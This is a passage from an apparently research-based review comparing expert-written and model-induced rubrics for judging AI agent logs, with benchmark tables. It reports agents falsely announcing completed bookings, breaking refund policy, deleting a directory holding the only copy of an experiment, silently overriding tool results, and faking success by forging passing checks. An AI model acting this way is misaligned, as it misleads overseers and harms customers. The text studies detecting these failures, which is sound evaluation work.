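| Agreement scale, with instructions about debugging | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 80% | 16.1 | 58% |

RUBICON's scores already used the agreement scale with instructions about debugging, so the last row is the fair comparison. In that row, the judge got 40 conversations right with SPUR's criteria, two more than with RUBICON's, and passed six bad ones, compared with 11 for RUBICON's. RUBICON still had better separation and yield, but its lead in separation fell from ninefold to 1.7 times.

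Accuracy rose by 22 points without any change to the wording of SPUR's criteria. A company that finds its checklist unreliable should therefore try another rating scale and a better description of the service before it rewrites the criteria. The result also makes the engineer's list harder to assess, because the paper doesn't make clear which scale the judge used for the two Bing lists. If the judge used a numerical scale, the edited list may be better than it appears.

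### Full agent logs with known outcomes

The debugging conversations were chats between a programmer and an assistant. Quinn and colleagues instead tested rubrics on full agent logs, including tool calls. They started from a generic hand-written rubric in the style of G-Eval, a widely used prompt for judging text. The judge applied it to 85 τ-bench runs with known results. A model then read the runs the judge had got wrong, along with their true results, and rewrote the rubric. After several rounds, the researchers kept the version whose judgments best matched the results of another 26 runs.

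The revised rubric has five criteria. The agent must verify the customer's identity, check the order, fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, call its tools without errors and communicate clearly. The judge then applied both rubrics to 62 runs of other tasks. Only ten of those runs had succeeded.

| | Revised rubric | Generic rubric | Always answering "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
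| Accuracy | 77.4% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| Failed runs passed | 6 of 52 | 9 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Successful runs recognised | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Wrongly passed runs fell from nine to six, a drop of a third, though the paper describes it as "roughly half". The verdicts differed on only three logs, and the revised rubric was right on all three. That is weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. With only three disagreements, no result could have been statistically significant, although Quinn and colleagues argue that the overall tie is genuine and not due to low statistical power.

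Neither rubric worked well. With each, the judge missed eight of the ten successful runs, and its scores ranked successful runs above failed ones no more often than chance. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model that was also the agent. A current judge would probably do much better with either rubric, and the difference between the rubrics might then grow or disappear.

All three logs came from airline tasks in which the agent sounded as if it had succeeded. In one, the booking tool rejected a payment because the amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. With the revised rubric, the judge correctly failed the run but cited the identity check as the main criterion. A developer who trusted that explanation would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

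Quinn and colleagues repeated the test on WebShop, a simulated online shop that awards partial credit for how well a purchase fits the request. The judge ranked the runs slightly better with the revised rubric than with the generic one (its scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the true scores, against 0.37), but its scores were further from the true ones on average (0.34 away, against 0.29). It passed 22 of the 47 failed runs with the revised rubric and 23 with the generic one.

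The generic rubric provides little evidence of what an expert could achieve, because it was not written for an airline or a shop. An experienced customer-service manager would probably have included several of the induced criteria from the start, such as verifying identity and checking the order.

### RubricBench: people ahead by more than 20 points

RubricBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, shows a much clearer advantage for lists written by people. Each of its 1,147 items consists of an instruction, two answers and a record of which answer people preferred. The judge applies a list of criteria to both answers and must pick the preferred one, so guessing would be right half the time.

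Nine annotators with experience evaluating language models took part. For each instruction, two of them independently wrote a list without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two drafts, keeping the points on which they agreed and removing subjective or inessential ones. Most of the final lists had four to six yes-or-no questions. The team also tried some of the lists on other model answers to check that they could separate good answers from bad.

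For the comparison, each judge model wrote its own list from the same instruction. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of the seven judges got right.

| Judge | Human list | Its own list | Human lead over its own list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
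| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |

Stronger judges did not write much better lists. The model-written lists seem to be the problem, because people struggled with them too. On 100 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the right answer 92% of the time with the human-written lists and 61% of the time with lists written by Gemini.

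Extra computation didn't close the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled lists from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the models refine their lists made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human list, and 85.3% with up to eight.

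### Missing criteria and extra criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria on the lists directly. For five published methods of generating checklists, they used a model to match each generated criterion with the human ones.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Rubric recall (human criteria also on the list) | Generated criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
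| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because it starts from broad quality dimensions that people chose, but it still missed nearly half of the human criteria.

The paper's name for the last column, "hallucination rate", is too harsh. A generated criterion matches a human one only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a general check that an explanation is detailed does not match a human check that it mentions a particular concept. An unmatched criterion may also be a good one that the annotators didn't think of or that the reviewer removed.

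Another part of the paper supports this reading. A model rated how necessary individual criteria were for the user's request. It gave the lowest of five ratings, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The 17.9% is far below the 54% to 76% of model-written criteria that had no match. The matching is also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample.

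RubricBench's accuracy figures come from pairs that Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose to be difficult. They looked for complicated instructions, faulty reasoning behind a plausible answer, and rejected answers that were at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred ones, better formatted or more confident. This explains why two judges without a list did worse than guessing. A random sample of answers would probably show a smaller gap. But companies that use agents routinely face persuasive failures, as Advani's logs of falsely announced actions showed.

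RubricBench doesn't test induced rubrics, because the models wrote all their lists from the instruction. It even uses Auto-Rubric, which normally learns from preference pairs, as a prompt for writing a list for each task.

### Showing the model what experts wrote

Dhole tested whether a model writes better lists after reading examples from experts, in this case the physicians' lists in HealthBench. In a method called RubricRAG, the model first receives the physicians' lists for 20 similar conversations, then writes a list for the new one. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt.)

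The table shows results for 300 conversations. Qwen3-14B wrote the generated lists, and a smaller model scored one physician's reply to each conversation twice, once with the generated list and once with the physicians' own. The correlation measures how similarly the two lists ranked the replies.

| How the model produced its list | Similarity to the physicians' list (0 to 1) | Correlation with scores from the physicians' list | Average score of the replies |
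|---|---|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| After reading lists for 20 random conversations | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| After training on physicians' lists | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| After reading lists for 20 similar conversations | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

With the physicians' own lists, the average score was 0.37. Examples from similar conversations gave the best results, and training the model on the physicians' lists worked no better than showing it some of them. Retrieving these examples also lowered the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed, from 56% to 41%, but it made the model's own criteria more repetitive. A correlation of 0.55 is still too low for the generated lists to replace the physicians'.

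The average of −0.04 in the first row is strange, since physicians wrote the replies. An example in the paper suggests one cause. A woman in labour at a rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The model's list has five criteria with positive points and five with negative, but all five negative criteria describe good behaviour. For instance, a reply loses five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so a flawless reply would score 0.

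The model had confused a criterion about a fault with a criterion about avoiding it. In the corresponding RubricRAG list, only one of the five negative criteria has this problem, and a flawless reply would score 0.82. One example can't show how common the mistake is, but anyone using model-written criteria should check that every criterion with negative points describes a fault.

### What labelled preferences add

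In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) induced criteria from about 36,000 labelled preference pairs and applied them to RubricBench's 1,147 items, a test missing from RubricBench itself.

A model first reads each training pair and proposes criteria that tell the preferred response from the rejected one. After merging similar proposals, the researchers have a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small neural network then learns which of them suit a given request, since a criterion about computer code is no use for a question about medicine. For each criterion, the judge compares the two responses and gives a value z between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the first response is better. The method adds these up:

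F = Σ (relevance to the request × general weight × z).

If F is above 0, the first reply wins. Suppose two criteria apply to a pair of replies from the refund agent. The first reply asks which order the customer means, so z = 1.25 on a criterion whose relevance times weight is 0.5. The second reply is warmer, so z = −1.25 on a criterion whose relevance times weight is 0.2. F is then 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375, so the first reply wins.

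Training adjusts the relevance values and the weights so that the preferred responses score clearly higher. The method then focuses on pairs that it still ranks wrongly or only narrowly ranks correctly. For the requests in these pairs, a model writes plausible but inferior responses and proposes criteria that would expose them. The method also removes criteria that contribute little. After three rounds, the bank of criteria is fixed, and the judge uses the six highest-ranked criteria for each new request.

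As the judge, GPT-OSS-120B reached 59.0% accuracy on RubricBench with lists it wrote itself, 82.8% with the induced criteria and 83.1% with the human lists. The last two figures differ by three pairs out of 1,147. Human lists were clearly better only on safety questions.

The two approaches had similar totals but disagreed on 307 pairs, or 27%. The induced criteria were right on 152 of these and the human lists on 155.

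Much of the improvement came from the learned weights. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, well below that of the human lists. The induced criteria therefore match the human ones only as part of a trained scoring system, and would lose most of their benefit in an ordinary checklist. Accuracy also fell, to 73.5%, when the model described what makes a good response instead of looking for differences within pairs.

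The test also gave the induced criteria some advantages. All the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed pairs whose text overlapped with the benchmark, but the criteria could still reflect the tastes of the people who labelled HelpSteer3. The people who wrote RubricBench's lists had no preference labels to learn from.

The criteria transferred well to other judges. Four other models scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the bank unchanged. This is more encouraging than Ryan and colleagues' finding that criteria developed with one judge worked less well with another.

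On three more general benchmarks, the induced criteria made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no list and 87.2% with the induced criteria, but only 78.5% with lists it wrote itself. When a judge is usually right without a list, a poor one can make its judgments worse.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The four main tests gave people and models different information to work with.

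| Test | What the people had | What the other list came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biyani and colleagues | An induced list from another service and their knowledge of the assistant | 50 labelled conversations | Tie on accuracy |
| Quinn and colleagues | A general idea of good performance | The generic list and 111 runs with known results | Too few disagreements to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | The instruction for each task | The same instruction | People far ahead |
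| Sun and colleagues | The instruction for each task | About 36,000 preference pairs | Almost equal |

Human-written criteria had a large lead only when the model had no labels. With enough labels, the induced criteria matched them on the same benchmark, so the tie in RUBICON's test does not contradict RubricBench. But 50 labelled conversations are very different from 36,000 pairs, and nobody has shown how many labels an agent's developer would need to match a good expert list.

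The size of the human lead also depends on having a separate list for each task. A refund service would need a single list to cover thousands of conversations. Dhole's comparison of specific and general criteria suggests that this list would judge less well than RubricBench's task-specific lists, even if the same experts wrote it.

A hand-written list can also do badly because it was written for people to use. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), experts set the quality dimensions and weights for judging coding agents' work, and refined the description of each score until human graders agreed closely. A judge model given the same rubric did not agree well enough with those graders. The researchers then used the disagreements to rewrite the judge's scoring instructions over several rounds, specifying the evidence it needed and the boundaries between scores. They kept the dimensions, weights and human scores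 the same, and the judge reached human-level agreement on several dimensions. A test that gives the judge an expert's first draft may therefore underestimate how good the expert's criteria are.

No study has yet compared a list that experts wrote from scratch for one service with a list induced from that service's logs, including tool calls, although this is the comparison a company most needs. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark based on business cases, uses a procedure that would suit such a test. Annotators write their own criteria and grade an answer with them before they see the automated list or its score. They then compare the two sets of scores and either say which they prefer or rate them as equivalent.

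The test would also need an independent record of which conversations went well. *Rubricon* (2026), which is unrelated to RUBICON, scores the same responses with generated and expert-written lists on four benchmarks and measures how similarly the two lists rank them. This is a good way to find out whether a generated list can replace an expert's, but it counts every disagreement against the generated list, even if the expert's list is wrong.

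Finally, the test would have to be larger than those done so far on agent conversations. Suppose that on 20% of the logs, one list leads to the right verdict and the other to a wrong one. The researchers would then need about 145 labelled logs for an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference in accuracy, and about 615 for a five-point difference.

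## Failures that human reviewers catch and induced lists miss

Two lists can be equally accurate and still miss different faults. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares an induced list with what experts had found in the same logs. For earlier research, the experts had read about 500 agent logs on each of three benchmarks, listed the types of failure and explained why individual runs failed. Lu and colleagues gave the logs to AutoTraceGT, a method in which language models label what the agent does and group the labels into categories, batch by batch, until new logs yield almost no new categories. GPT-5 then checked how much the two sets of findings overlapped.

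| Benchmark | Experts' failure types covered | Experts' explanations of single runs covered | Induced categories with an expert counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 75% | 82% | 60% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 74% | 58% | 63% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 91% | 88% | 89% |

(The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the categories in the paper, so the counting method is unclear.)

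The induced categories covered most of the experts' failure types, but on GAIA they did not account for 42% of the experts' explanations of particular failures. An induced list can miss a fault for several reasons, and more logs would address only some of them.

### Faults that the log does not show

WebVoyager attributes 25% of its agent's failures to visual grounding, which means connecting an instruction with the right thing on the screen. For example, an agent might click the wrong one of two similar buttons. AutoLibra produced no metric for this problem. It showed reviewers every step as text so that people and agents would see the same kind of record, although it notes that screenshots are standard for web tasks. If the agents also worked from text, as this suggests, some visual faults may never have occurred.

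Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that AutoLibra observes only behaviour and can't interpret the model's internal representations. But WebVoyager's creators found these faults without needing to look inside the model. A reviewer with the screenshots could probably have written "it clicked the wrong button", and AutoLibra could have turned that comment into a metric.

Sometimes the missing evidence is the final state of the environment. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe Sauron, a judge that searches both the log and the final state and checks each claim against its source before reaching a verdict. They planted faults in runs of a personal-assistant agent and paired each faulty run with a clean one. In a "silent write failure", the agent's action changes nothing, as if the refund tool had returned a confirmation but the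 payment system contained no refund. In a "state mismatch", the agent's claims contradict the environment.

Each score below is the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of clean runs it flagged, so guessing would score about 0. All the judges used GPT-5.6 Sol, and each type of fault had 49 pairs.

| Judge | Evidence | State mismatch | Silent write failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Full log | −0.94 | −0.20 |
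| Gandalf | Full log and final state | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Archipelago | Changes between snapshots of the environment | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Sauron | Searches of the log and final state | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Autorubric and Gandalf did worse than guessing on both faults, even though both had the full log and Gandalf could also inspect the final state. Access to the evidence was therefore not enough without a systematic comparison. The log also matters, since Sauron's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81 in a separate test when it could see only the final state. The same researchers designed the faults and Sauron, which may have favoured their judge.

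Human reviewers also miss some failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents doing research tasks, reports that many failures leave no trace in the agent's write-up. For example, an agent may describe a method it never ran. The researchers could detect this only by comparing the write-up with the agent's code and logs. If reviewers read only the closing message, their comments will not mention such a fault, and a method that learns from those comments will have no examples of it to learn from.

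### Faults too rare for the sample

Sotopia rates social agents on seven dimensions, and AutoLibra recovered two of them, goal completion and believability. According to Zhu and colleagues, these two often capture the behaviour behind three others: financial and material benefits, knowledge, and keeping secrets. Because AutoLibra is designed to limit redundancy, this overlap favoured a single broad metric for reaching goals. The remaining two dimensions, relationships and social rules, concern behaviours that the researchers call "long-tailed", meaning each occurs rarely.

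A simple calculation shows how easily this happens. AutoLibra induced its Sotopia metrics from 80 logs. Suppose a fault occurs independently in 1% of runs. Then

probability that no log contains it = 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.45

probability that fewer than two logs contain it = 0.99⁸⁰ + 80 × 0.01 × 0.99⁷⁹ = 0.81.

The second figure matters because a method based on recurring points may leave out a fault that appears only once. Reviewers must also mention the fault. If they do so only half the time, the chance of no comment rises to 0.67, and the chance of fewer than two comments rises to 0.94.

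If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, the company would need to review 299 logs for a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and about 470 for at least two. At up to five minutes per log, reviewing 470 would take up to 39 hours. These figures assume the reviewers notice every case. Yet a service with 10,000 conversations a day would have about 100 such failures every day.

Experts can write criteria for failures they have not yet seen. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew up 88 failure categories from an initial reading of failed runs and from earlier research, and deliberately included some they had not yet observed. When language models sorted 6,967 mistakes into these categories, ten categories remained empty. A list induced from those runs would not have contained these ten, though some of them may describe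 failures that never happen.

### Faults that nobody complained about

Suppose a company gives refunds only within 30 days, and a customer asks for one after 40. The agent issues it anyway, and the customer thanks it and clicks thumbs up. A method that learns from ratings will treat the conversation as a good example, and may even infer that customers like agents who don't mention the time limit. A reviewer who knows the policy would see the breach immediately.

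Test results can hide breaches too, as Cao and colleagues found in successful τ-bench runs. They also sorted the violations by type. Among those in GPT-5's airline successes, 35% were actions that broke company policy and 30% were false statements about the policy. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the shares were 30% and 48%. A customer would have little reason to doubt a confident but false statement about the rules. (The customers in τ-bench are simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real ones would object.)

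Advani points out that runs in which the agent breaks a rule but reaches the right result do not overlap with runs in which it falsely announces success. A database check catches the false announcements but passes the rule-breaking runs, because their result is right. A company that induces criteria from test results should therefore expect to learn more about false announcements than about broken rules.

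Some harm goes unnoticed because it lies outside the task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still passed its test. An audit of 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of these cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. Two language models carried out the audit and disagreed more on safety than on anything else, so the count is uncertain. The unsafe actions occurred in at most 65 runs, under 3% of the total, so a small sample could also miss them.

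Expert reviewers can apply standards that nobody has written down. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their policy checks can't do this, because each check needs an explicit rule to compare with the agent's behaviour.

### Faults equally common in good and bad runs

Several induction methods keep a criterion only if it helps to predict success. Suppose an agent skips the identity check in 30 of 100 successful runs and in 30 of 100 failed ones. The criterion "the agent verifies the customer's identity" then doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and a method such as RuHarness would eventually retire it. A company would still want the criterion, because the check exists to stop impostors. Most customers are not impostors, so skipping the check rarely affects whether they get what they asked for.

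Criteria that no agent violates have the same problem. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, these included tone, protecting personal data and referring to the right account. RuHarness's admission test would reject all three, since no failed run violates them. That makes sense for deciding what to fix next, but a permanent checklist built this way would not catch the problem if a later version of the agent began to reveal customers' addresses.

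Whether a mistake leads to failure also depends on the environment. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents that made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, while computer-use agents did so only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a software agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong. The same careless assumption could therefore look harmless in one setting and harmful in another, but a reviewer reading the log can object to it in both.

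### When the agent should have refused or asked

RubricBench contains two examples in which a list led the judge to the wrong verdict. In the first, a user wants Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and can "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written list requires the answer to admit this, state which cases it supports and provide code for those. The model-written list requires a specific library and code for every case. With the model's list, the judge chose an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that explained the limits and offered code for a subset of cases.

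In the second example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human list requires the assistant to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it instead of guessing. The model's list checks the calculation instead, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% beat one in which the assistant asked for the rate.

A list written from a request tends to contain what the user requested, so an answer that declines or asks a question fails most of the items. In conversation A, the customer asked for a refund. An agent that first asked "Is this about the kettle or the lamp?" would not have issued a refund yet, so it might score poorly on a list of refund steps.

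The same problem appears in RubricBench's safety questions, where the better answer is often a refusal. The table shows the percentage of safety pairs that judges got right.

| List | Combinations of method and judge | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 8 | 25–39% |
| Human-written | 4 | 89–95% |

Judges using model-written lists scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they systematically preferred the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 already had this preference without a list, scoring only 33% and 34%. The human-written lists corrected it, but the model-written ones did not. There were only about 80 safety pairs, and Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary safety questions.

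Almost all the model-written lists were generated from the task, so this is indirect evidence about induced lists. But human lists also did better on safety than the criteria that Sun and colleagues induced from preference pairs. Inducing criteria from user ratings could make the problem worse. A customer who is told that a refund is impossible may leave at once, and the agent would then lose points under SPUR's criterion against abrupt endings, even though it was right to refuse.

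### Silent corrections of tool results

An agent sometimes receives a wrong result from a tool and continues with a different value, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) calls this a silent tool-output override. For example, a calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30, and the agent uses 30 in its next step.

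The study gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a plausible wrong number 15% of the time. A program then labelled the logs. It recorded a check if the agent repeated the calculation, and a spreading error if the wrong number appeared in later work. The table covers five of the models and includes only the wrong results whose later effect the program could determine.

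| Model | Used the wrong result | Replaced it silently |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 10% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 37% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2% | 10% |

In the remaining cases, the agent repeated the calculation or mentioned the problem. The figures for silent replacement are approximate because the program detected comments about errors by searching for certain phrases. Judged against the labels of two human annotators, 75% to 87% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 50% to 71% of the cases the annotators identified.

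The program that labels these runs doesn't count it as checking when an agent silently corrects the calculator, but it does count each calculation repeated by an agent stuck in a loop. One of the researchers reviewed 81 logs and found the label for checking wrong in 14, including 12 where the program had counted a repeated call as a check. Agreement beyond chance was low, with a kappa of only 0.29. Inducing a rubric from such labels could suggest that checking tool results doesn't matter, because many agents in the "unchecked" group had dealt with the error.

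An agent that corrects a tool's error without reporting it would pass a test of the final answer. That may be harmless in arithmetic, but an agent in a refund service that replaces the payment system's amount with its own should tell someone, even if its figure is right, because the system may be giving other customers the wrong amount.

Agents can silently correct only what they can work out for themselves. In a second experiment, five models looked up molecular energies that they could not recalculate, and the researchers planted wrong values among the results. The models used the wrong value in 97% of the cases where its effect was clear, and reran a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718 cases. If the first lookup was wrong, the final answer was right only 2% to 4% of the time. The researchers knew which values were wrong, but a reviewer with an ordinary log would see a plausible number and an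 agent that used it correctly. Order records are more like molecular energies than arithmetic, since an agent can't calculate what a customer paid for a lamp.

Reviewers are not a reliable standard for whether agents checked their work either. Two people judged this in 40 logs without seeing the program's labels, and their agreement with each other was also just 0.29.

### Missing criteria and misapplied criteria

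A judge using an induced list can miss a fault because the list lacks the right criterion or because the judge misapplies it. The simplest way to tell which happened is to have a person apply the same list to the same log. If the person flags the fault, the judge misapplied the criterion. If nothing on the list describes the fault, the criterion is missing.

Zhang and colleagues describe four errors that judges made with human-written lists.

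| Error | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| Treated a requirement as optional | It noted that an answer lacked the complete code the list required, then chose that answer for its better explanation |
| Changed the priorities | It noted that neither answer named a real professional quarterback, as the list required, then chose the one that met four of the five items |
| Added its own criterion | Both answers met every item, so it chose the one with "healthy hydration practices" |
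| Avoided rejecting an answer | It chose code that compiled, although the part that should have done the conversion consisted only of comments |

Better lists could prevent some of these errors. The second judge had no rule that failing an essential item outweighs passing the others, and the third had no rule for a tie. The paper doesn't report how often each error occurred, but the best judges still got about 15% of RubricBench's pairs wrong when they used human-written lists.

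Agent logs are harder to judge because the judge must first find the fault. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) published 148 logs in which people had marked the errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues reused these logs and turned each of TRAIL's 21 error types into a criterion of the form "the trace contains no such error". Rahman and colleagues tested six models on finding the first mistake in a run, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested methods for finding the step that caused a failure.

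| Logs | What the judge had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, general research tasks | Location and type of each error | 44% (Sauron) |
| TRAIL, coding tasks | Location and type of each error | 10% (Sauron) |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | First mistake | 32.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | First mistake | 26.8% |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, average over several kinds of task | Step that caused the failure | 34% |

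Sauron used GPT-5.6 Sol here. TRAIL's original judging method scored 22% on the research tasks and 4% on the coding tasks with the same model. The 2025 figure isn't strictly comparable because the newer study used its own rules for matching locations.

The six models tested on locating first mistakes included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better. People can do the task with reasonable consistency, as two annotators working independently reached a kappa of 0.73 on where the first mistake occurred. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. The low scores of general-purpose judges may therefore be due more to a lack of suitable training than to a lack of information in the logs.

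Judges do much better with specific criteria. Sauron's F1 for finding unmet criteria was 0.96 on 2,586 human-labelled criteria for a personal assistant, such as whether the agent checked a particular bank account before reporting a total. Its F1 on TRAIL's general error types was 0.53 for the research tasks and 0.68 for the coding tasks. The gap isn't due to wording alone, because the logs also differ and TRAIL provides no final state to inspect. But a broad criterion such as "the agent makes no reasoning errors" may give the judge too little guidance to find the fault.

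Sauron's judgments differed from the human annotators' on only 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these differences were about how to read the criterion, not about the evidence. Sauron was stricter in 48 cases. In 34 of them, it failed the agent over literal wording or one part of a criterion that the annotators considered met overall. In the other 14, it counted an action as violating a negative criterion when the annotators did not. Adding more criteria would not resolve these differences in interpretation.

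### Failures that reviewers overlook

Human reviewers miss failures too. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) compares ten professional annotators with an automatic tester on two agents, a trip planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator invented three customers per agent, talked to the agent as each one, and noted what went wrong. The tester reads the agent's code, interviews its developer, searches for research on similar systems, and lists likely weaknesses. It then holds conversations designed to expose each weakness, making them harder when the agent does well. The tester doesn't induce criteria from old logs, but the comparison shows what a systematic search can add to people's observations.

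The table gives some of the results. A higher score from the tester means that the agent handled the problem better.

| Agent | Possible weakness | Annotators who raised it | Tester's score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Losing track of the conversation | 7 | 7.2 |
| Travel | Tone | 5 | Not tested |
| Travel | Unsafe or illegal requests | 0 | 5.8 |
| Travel | Contradictory requirements | 0 | 8.9 |
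| Articles | Citations | 8 | 6.0 |
| Articles | Tone | 3 | Not tested |
| Articles | Overconfidence | 0 | 5.6 |
| Articles | Contradictory requirements | 0 | 3.5 |

The tester never examined tone, which half the annotators criticised in the travel agent. It examined nine areas that no annotator raised. Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that it found more diverse and severe failures than the experts, but the agents scored 7.4 or higher in six of those nine areas, so they mostly passed these tests. The clearest new failure was the article writer's handling of contradictory requirements. The tester took 20 to 30 minutes, while organising and completing the human round took ten days.

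Induced lists can also include distinctions that experts didn't make. In the study by Lu and colleagues, 40% of the induced categories for ALFWorld and 37% of those for GAIA had no counterpart on the experts' list. One covered agents that do nothing when they must act. The experts had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but those apply only when the agent tries something. Another covered agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out. On WebShop, the experts' broad label "inefficient plan" covered an agent that kept switching between turning pages and starting again without using what it had seen. The induced description was more specific, which would make it easier for a developer to act on.

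Rahman and colleagues prepared 88 categories of mistakes in advance, but none covered agents faking success, for example by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passing check. They discovered this pattern only when they examined mistakes that didn't fit any of the categories.

Reviewers who are short of time may read only the end of a log and miss the mistake. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs in the same study, the final step looked correct on its own. A method that checks every step has an advantage in such runs, provided that its judge can recognise the mistake.

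## Combining the two and checking the result

A company that can afford both kinds of list should combine them, because experts can forbid harms that agents haven't caused yet, and logs show agent habits the experts didn't think of. No study has tested the procedure below from start to finish, but researchers have tried most of its steps separately, usually on material other than customer-service logs.

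### From policy and logs to one list

The refund company should first draft criteria from its policy, the law and the harms it already knows about, before anyone reads a log. Most conversations are harmless, and a writer who has just read a hundred of them could easily forget about impostors. Each criterion should come with a quotation from the rule behind it. Qin and colleagues require this of their model, and a program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the source. The check catches invented rules but not omitted or misread ones.

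Mistakes at this stage tend to show up in the first trial. If nearly every agent breaks a criterion, the policy may be out of date, or the criterion may be stricter than the policy. If the verdict is always "not applicable", the criterion may describe a situation that doesn't arise, or it may guard against a rare harm, in which case the company should keep it.

Next, reviewers comment on a sample of logs, and a model groups their comments into criteria. The reviewers should not see the policy list first, because they would probably look for what is on it. The model should also receive customers' complaints and refunds the company later had to reverse, since a reviewer can't see from conversation A that the money went to the wrong order. Faulty criteria are usually about the customer's mood, a single product or a harmless local habit. Reading two or three of the logs behind each criterion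 is normally enough to spot them.

People then merge the lists, as the experts did for Critic Rubrics. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for building and checking lists of criteria, provides a useful test. Its model may merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. By this test, "the agent confirms the order" and "the agent confirms the amount" should stay separate, because an agent can do one without the other. If two criteria on the finished list always get the same verdict, they may be duplicates. If reviewers agree on what happened but not on the verdict, the criterion may combine two points.

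People should also delete criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) compared their tool, EvalGen, with a fully automatic method. An EvalGen user edits the criteria a model suggests and grades some outputs, and the tool picks the checks that best match those grades. For product descriptions, four checks from EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine from the automatic method caught 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of the good outputs. For summaries of medical calls, both methods caught only a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks instead of five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which probably helped EvalGen.

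Finally, the company should record where each criterion came from, because its origin determines what evidence should count against it.

| Criterion | Origin | Good reason to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals another customer's address | Law and policy | The rule changes |
| The agent issues a refund before it has established the order | A reviewer's comment | Reviewers no longer consider it a fault |
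| The agent repeats a failed call unchanged | Failed runs | It has no link with failure in new logs |
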